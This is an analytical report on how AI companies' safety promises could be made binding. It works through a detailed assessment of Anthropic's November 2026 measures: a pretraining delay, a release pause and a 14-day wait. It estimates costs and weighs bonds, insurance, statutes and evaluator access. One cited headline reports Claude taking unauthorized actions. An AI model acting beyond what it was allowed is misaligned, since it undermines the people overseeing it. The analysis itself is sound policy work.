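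| Supermajority | More people must agree | Large shareholders acting together | Grows with the required share |
| Special share | One holder can block a change | The holder, or whoever can cancel the share | High if the holder never has to explain a refusal |
| Attorney general's agreement | The company must win over a public official or face a lawsuit | A later attorney general, or a new law | Moderate, because officials can renegotiate |
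| Assets lost on withdrawal | The company pays as soon as it withdraws | Whoever can waive the payment, or a court that calls it a penalty | High, because an honest correction costs the same |

A supermajority requirement gives less protection when one group already holds most of the votes. If Anthropic's charter required two-thirds of all votes for some change, founders with 50.1 percent would need only about a third of the remaining votes. Because shareholders often gain from such a change, the voters should include people who would lose from it.

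How well a special share, or a guardian board with similar powers, protects a promise depends on who appoints the shareholder or the board's members. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business over that board's objection, and a judge refused to block the sale. The board still exists, but the brand's next owner, Magnum, later changed its membership by imposing a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made several long-serving members ineligible.

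A company can deter its own withdrawal with a smaller stake than it needs to deter a breach. Example AI's bond against breach had to be large partly because a breach might go unproved, whereas a withdrawal is public. To make withdrawal as expensive as waiting, the company has to forfeit only $380 million on top of the bad press. It could place shares worth that amount with a trustee, who would give them to a charity if the company withdrew the promise before a fixed date. If the cost of waiting (K) might rise to $1 billion, the company would have to stake $980 million.

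Locking in a promise makes mistakes harder to correct, and Anthropic's experience suggests that companies will make them. Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research in version 3.0, clarified it five weeks later and revised it again in July. If it had locked in the first definition, it might have had to treat a safe model as dangerous, or might have missed a dangerous one. Designers should therefore lock in the promised action and the procedure for changing it more firmly than the measurements.

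A rule could also let a company tighten its terms at once but loosen them only after 180 days. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have given the Trust its new powers on 29 April, but it could not have removed the pause until 23 August. An outsider would have to decide which changes were stricter, and a package like version 3.4, which tightened some terms and loosened others, would have to be split into separate changes. In an emergency, the same outsider could approve a temporary exception within days.

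### Warning signs

A company often starts to undo a promise by changing a definition shortly before it would have to keep the promise. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and it activated the standard the same month. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats did not involve such insiders. That may be right, but a change made just before a commitment takes effect deserves outside review.

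Softer wording is another sign that a company is weakening its promise. "Will" becomes "aim to", or a requirement becomes a goal or a recommendation to the industry. A new exception that depends on what competitors do is also a sign, particularly if the company judges their conduct itself.

A guardian body may weaken if its seats stay empty, if its directors also sit on the board they supervise, or if fewer people see the full evidence. Anthropic's public listing is a case to watch. Because the Trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the requirement to have an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

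A company's structure is most at risk before a share offering, a merger or a very large funding round, when new investors can ask for changes as a condition of paying. OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control while it was raising billions of dollars. Before such a deal, anyone relying on a promise should reread the charter and voting rules, and ask whether the company has approached a regulator about changing an agreement.

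Critics also need dated copies of every version, because a company's summary of a revision may leave out the changes they care about most. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and, for several revisions, provides a copy with the changes marked. Its archive has no marked copy for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the pause, so readers have to compare it with the previous version themselves.

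## A worked assessment: Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced three measures to slow the company's work. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes later models more powerful.

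### What Anthropic promised

In announcing the pretraining delay, Anthropic was mostly reporting something it had already done. It had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Its only promise is that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

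Anthropic's October prospectus makes it less likely that the company missed its schedule and then called the delay restraint, as some critics suspect. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had already told investors it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, though nobody outside the company saw the original date.

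Anthropic also reported that the release pause was already in force. It will last until the company gets better at detecting misuse, but the published accounts give no target error rate for the filters and no review date. The pause does not affect models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November.

The 14-day wait is the most precise of the three measures, but Amodei calls it an experiment. It exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

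Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists other steps that Amodei reported: more than 18,000 security issues found and fixed, risk assessments that the Responsible Scaling Officer signs before larger training runs, and dozens of technical staff moved to alignment and security. These steps show that Anthropic is spending money on safety, but they don't oblige it to continue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's actions as "first steps" that it hopes to formalise.

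### The law Amodei wants

Amodei still expects rivals to copy a leading company's good practices, and he presents Anthropic's early steps as evidence that it believes in the rules it is asking for. But he does not think examples are enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that the public is at risk if even one company breaks its voluntary commitments.

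He proposes five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
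4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency can lengthen the wait.
5. The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement. Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law.

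Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold this power, according to Freedom Bunker. He also thinks large companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. Amodei's law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would spare most startups but not one about to catch up. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research.

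Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about state law and liability but doubts that the first three principles would have much force. Mowshowitz cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not easily game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He also objects that Amodei asserts without explanation both that companies can make the risks very small and that Anthropic would notice and stop if it could not build AI safely.

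The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time the measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median estimates, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
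| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the real effect would be slightly larger. The 14-day wait may therefore matter more than the six-week delay in the headlines. Lifland supports the first three principles and likes having a waiting period, but would make it longer. He thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

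### The parts that are missing

The table applies the seven parts of a binding promise to what Anthropic still has to do. "Blank" means the published accounts of the announcement contain nothing about that part.

| Part | Extending the pretraining delay | Pausing general release | Waiting 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Promisee | Blank | Blank | Blank |
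| Trigger | Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January | A new frontier model is ready before the misuse filters are good enough | Training ends on a model that advances the frontier |
| Verifier | Blank | Blank, though anyone can see a release | Blank, though METR may have enough access to check |
| Enforcer | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Sanction | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Amendment rule | Blank | Blank | Blank |

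The first two triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement. If it starts pretraining on 10 January, it will presumably say that it is satisfied, and no outsider will be able to show otherwise. Anthropic has used firmer conditions before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in 2026, each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic could publish similar criteria for January, such as requiring that a team of outside testers try and fail to copy the weights a set number of times.

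The 14-day wait has a better trigger but still has two gaps. Developers can use unfinished versions of a model, so Anthropic could prolong the last stage of training and use the model in the meantime. Anthropic also decides which jobs count as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei suggests an evaluator could judge which jobs qualify, but it does not say that anyone checks the wait or publishes a log of the jobs.

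### Estimating K, B and D

With those parts missing, whether Anthropic keeps these promises depends on how K, the cost of keeping one, compares with B, the expected cost of breaking it, and D, the cost of withdrawing it. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure these costs, but its revenue gives a rough scale. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third, so average daily revenue rose by about $55 million. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue.

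The estimates rest on five assumptions:

- **Revenue lost per day of delay:** $14 million to $110 million. The low figure credits new models with a quarter of the $55 million increase. The high figure credits them with all of it, then doubles the result to allow for customers lost to rivals.
- **Length of the delay:** 3 to 42 days for another six-week postponement of pretraining, 30 to 120 days for the release pause, and 1 to 14 days for each 14-day wait. The 120 days match the roughly four months for which Anthropic held back its Mythos model earlier in the year.
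- **Damage from a known breach:** 0.1 to 1 percent of a quarter's revenue, or $17 million to $168 million.
- **Chance that a breach becomes known:** 10 to 90 percent.
- **Damage from open withdrawal:** nothing to 0.5 percent of a quarter's revenue, or up to $84 million. The low figure is realistic, because Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after it dropped its promise to pause.

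| Measure | K | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another six-week pretraining delay | $42 million to $4.6 billion | $2 million to $151 million | $0 to $84 million |
| Release pause | $420 million to $13.2 billion | $2 million to $151 million | $0 to $84 million |
| One 14-day wait | $14 million to $1.5 billion | $2 million to $151 million | $0 to $84 million |

K is lost revenue, not lost profit. The difference may be small, because Anthropic would save little by selling less. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that the company has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. K also leaves out what Anthropic gains from caution, such as avoiding a theft or a lawsuit. The share price doesn't help estimate the costs. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its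 latest AI model over safety concerns*, but index funds had to buy the stock that same day.

The release pause fails the test across the whole range because even the lowest K is far above the highest D. Anthropic may still keep to the pause. Amodei says holding back Mythos probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months, so its leaders have accepted large losses before. Failing the test means only that the pause depends on their willingness to accept such losses again.

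For the 14-day wait, the ranges overlap, so the result depends on the assumptions. In a middle case, a day of delay costs $28 million and the new model makes capabilities research 40 percent faster than the old one did. Fourteen days of work with the old model would then take ten days with the new one, so the wait sets Anthropic back four days, which costs $112 million. If a breach has a 50 percent chance of becoming known and would then cost 0.5 percent of a quarter's revenue, and withdrawal costs 0.25 percent, B and D are both about $42 million. The promise fails because both are less than the cost of waiting.

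With the other assumptions unchanged, the promise still fails if a day's delay has its lowest value, which makes K $56 million, or if B, D or both have their highest values. But if the wait instead delays later models by only one day, K falls to $28 million and the promise holds. The deciding assumption is therefore how much each new model speeds up research. The break-even speedup is about 12 percent, which corresponds to a delay of a day and a half.

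METR's findings suggest that recent models were close to that point. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the five Opus models from 4.6 to 5.5 contributed equally, each sped up progress by about 12 percent. This calculation is crude, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

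The next models may add more. Anthropic says Claude now leads 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds. The wait is therefore a small burden while AI does little of the research and becomes a large one as AI takes over, which is when the wait is most needed.

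### Attaching the wait to each mechanism

A sanction needs tighter wording to refer to. The invented clause below would close the two gaps in the wait:

"For 14 days after training ends on a model that advances the frontier, and at any time before then, Anthropic shall use the model only to finish and test it, or for safety work that an outside evaluator has approved. Anthropic shall log every job."

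**Contract.** Anthropic could owe this duty to an independent trustee and place a bond with an escrow agent. In the middle case, with a 60 percent chance of proving a breach and a 5 percent chance of losing the bond by mistake, the bond must be at least (112 − 42) / 0.55, or $127 million. At the highest K, it would need to be about $2.7 billion. A court order would help little, because the 14 days could be over before a judge heard the case.

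**Insurance condition.** CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, so it could use liability insurance. An insurer could ask for the log every week and cancel the policy after a breach. But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, and could go without a policy of a few hundred million dollars.

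**Statute.** SB 53 would cover the wait if Anthropic included it in the framework it publishes under that law. In criticisms included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode says the company's separate compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Anthropic added the wait, breaking it would carry a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, and the company could later delete the clause.

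A federal law could do more because it would bind American rivals too, so Anthropic would lose fewer customers by waiting. It would also need larger penalties, because in the middle case a wait of 60 to 90 days means losing 17 to 26 days of progress, worth about $480 million to $720 million per model. The draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October would not have been enough. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A company that used a model on the third day instead of the fifteenth would rarely create a risk that anyone could prove was that large and imminent.

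Amodei's use of the word "experiment" gives Anthropic a defence against a claim of deception if it stops waiting. A regulator would have a stronger case if the company published a statement such as "We waited 14 days before using this model for capabilities research" and the log showed otherwise. Investors would find it harder to bring a claim, because breaking the promise might raise the share price. The law professor John Coffee says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosures cleared by the Securities and Exchange Commission limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

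A university could publish a scorecard showing when each frontier model finished training, when it was first used in capabilities research, and whether METR confirmed both dates. Customers and recruits would see a breach within days, but only if Anthropic let METR release the dates.

| Mechanism | Verifier | Enforcer | Sanction | Time to act | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
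| Contract with a bond | METR, using the log | Trustee and escrow agent | $127 million in the middle case | Weeks, unless the company sues | Ask a court to treat the bond as a penalty |
| Insurance condition | Insurer, using the log or METR's report | Insurer | Cancelled cover or a refused claim | Weeks to cancel, possibly years to refuse a claim | Change insurers or go without |
| Statute, using SB 53 | No official checker, so METR or a whistleblower | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Months or years | Delete the wait from the framework |
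| Deception claim | Investigators who can demand the log | FTC or a state attorney general | An order, and state penalties that vary with how a court counts violations | Years | End the experiment openly, or never claim to have waited |
| Public scorecard | The publisher, using METR's report | Customers and recruits | Lost business and staff | Days | Keep the dates confidential |

### What happens when one evaluator's access ends

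Combining these mechanisms has advantages. The scorecard works within days, and the bond imposes a definite loss. A federal statute could bind rivals that would never sign the contract. Deception law discourages the company from falsifying the log the other mechanisms rely on. The combination also supplies penalties, which an evaluator alone lacks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes Amodei's proposal for this weakness.

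But adding sanctions does not make a breach easier to prove. Suppose a report from METR has a 60 percent chance of proving a breach, which would trigger all five sanctions at a total cost of $200 million. With $42 million of expected damage from leaks and suspicion, B is 0.6 × 200 + 42, or $162 million. That is more than the $112 million cost of waiting, so Anthropic keeps its promise, assuming it cannot withdraw more cheaply.

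But suppose Anthropic can end METR's access for $40 million of bad press. Without METR's report, the trustee, the insurer, the attorney general, the regulator and the scorecard's publisher would all lack the evidence to act. Adding the $42 million from leaks, breaking the promise would cost $82 million, and waiting would cost more. Making the five sanctions ten times larger would not change this, because none of them would be applied.

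Independent evidence solves much of this problem. Assume that a protected employee has a 20 percent chance of proving the breach and a second auditor has a 30 percent chance. If these chances are independent of each other, the chance of proof without METR is 44 percent. The expected sanctions are then $88 million, and the total cost of shutting METR out and breaking the promise is $170 million, so Anthropic is better off waiting.

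The two sources have to draw on different evidence, because an auditor who reads the same falsified log as METR adds nothing. Anthropic's computing suppliers could provide some of that evidence. Anthropic will pay one of them, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, so it would have a motive to report a breach. SpaceXAI's records might show that a large job ran on the fifth day, though not what the job was for.

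The contract could also let the escrow agent return the bond only if an evaluator certifies within 30 days that Anthropic observed the waiting period. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could not issue the certificate and Anthropic would lose the money. The contract would need to name a substitute evaluator in case METR was late or closed down. Otherwise, Anthropic could lose $127 million even if it had observed the waiting period.

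The five mechanisms could also fail together if each refers to Anthropic's policy "as amended", because one new version would then end them all. Each should attach a dated copy instead. The definition of safety work poses a similar risk. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness. If Anthropic classifies such a project as safety work, METR will find no breach, so no sanction will follow. The evaluator should therefore rule on doubtful projects before they start and publish a summary of each ruling, so that the trustee and the insurer can see whether the exemption is growing.
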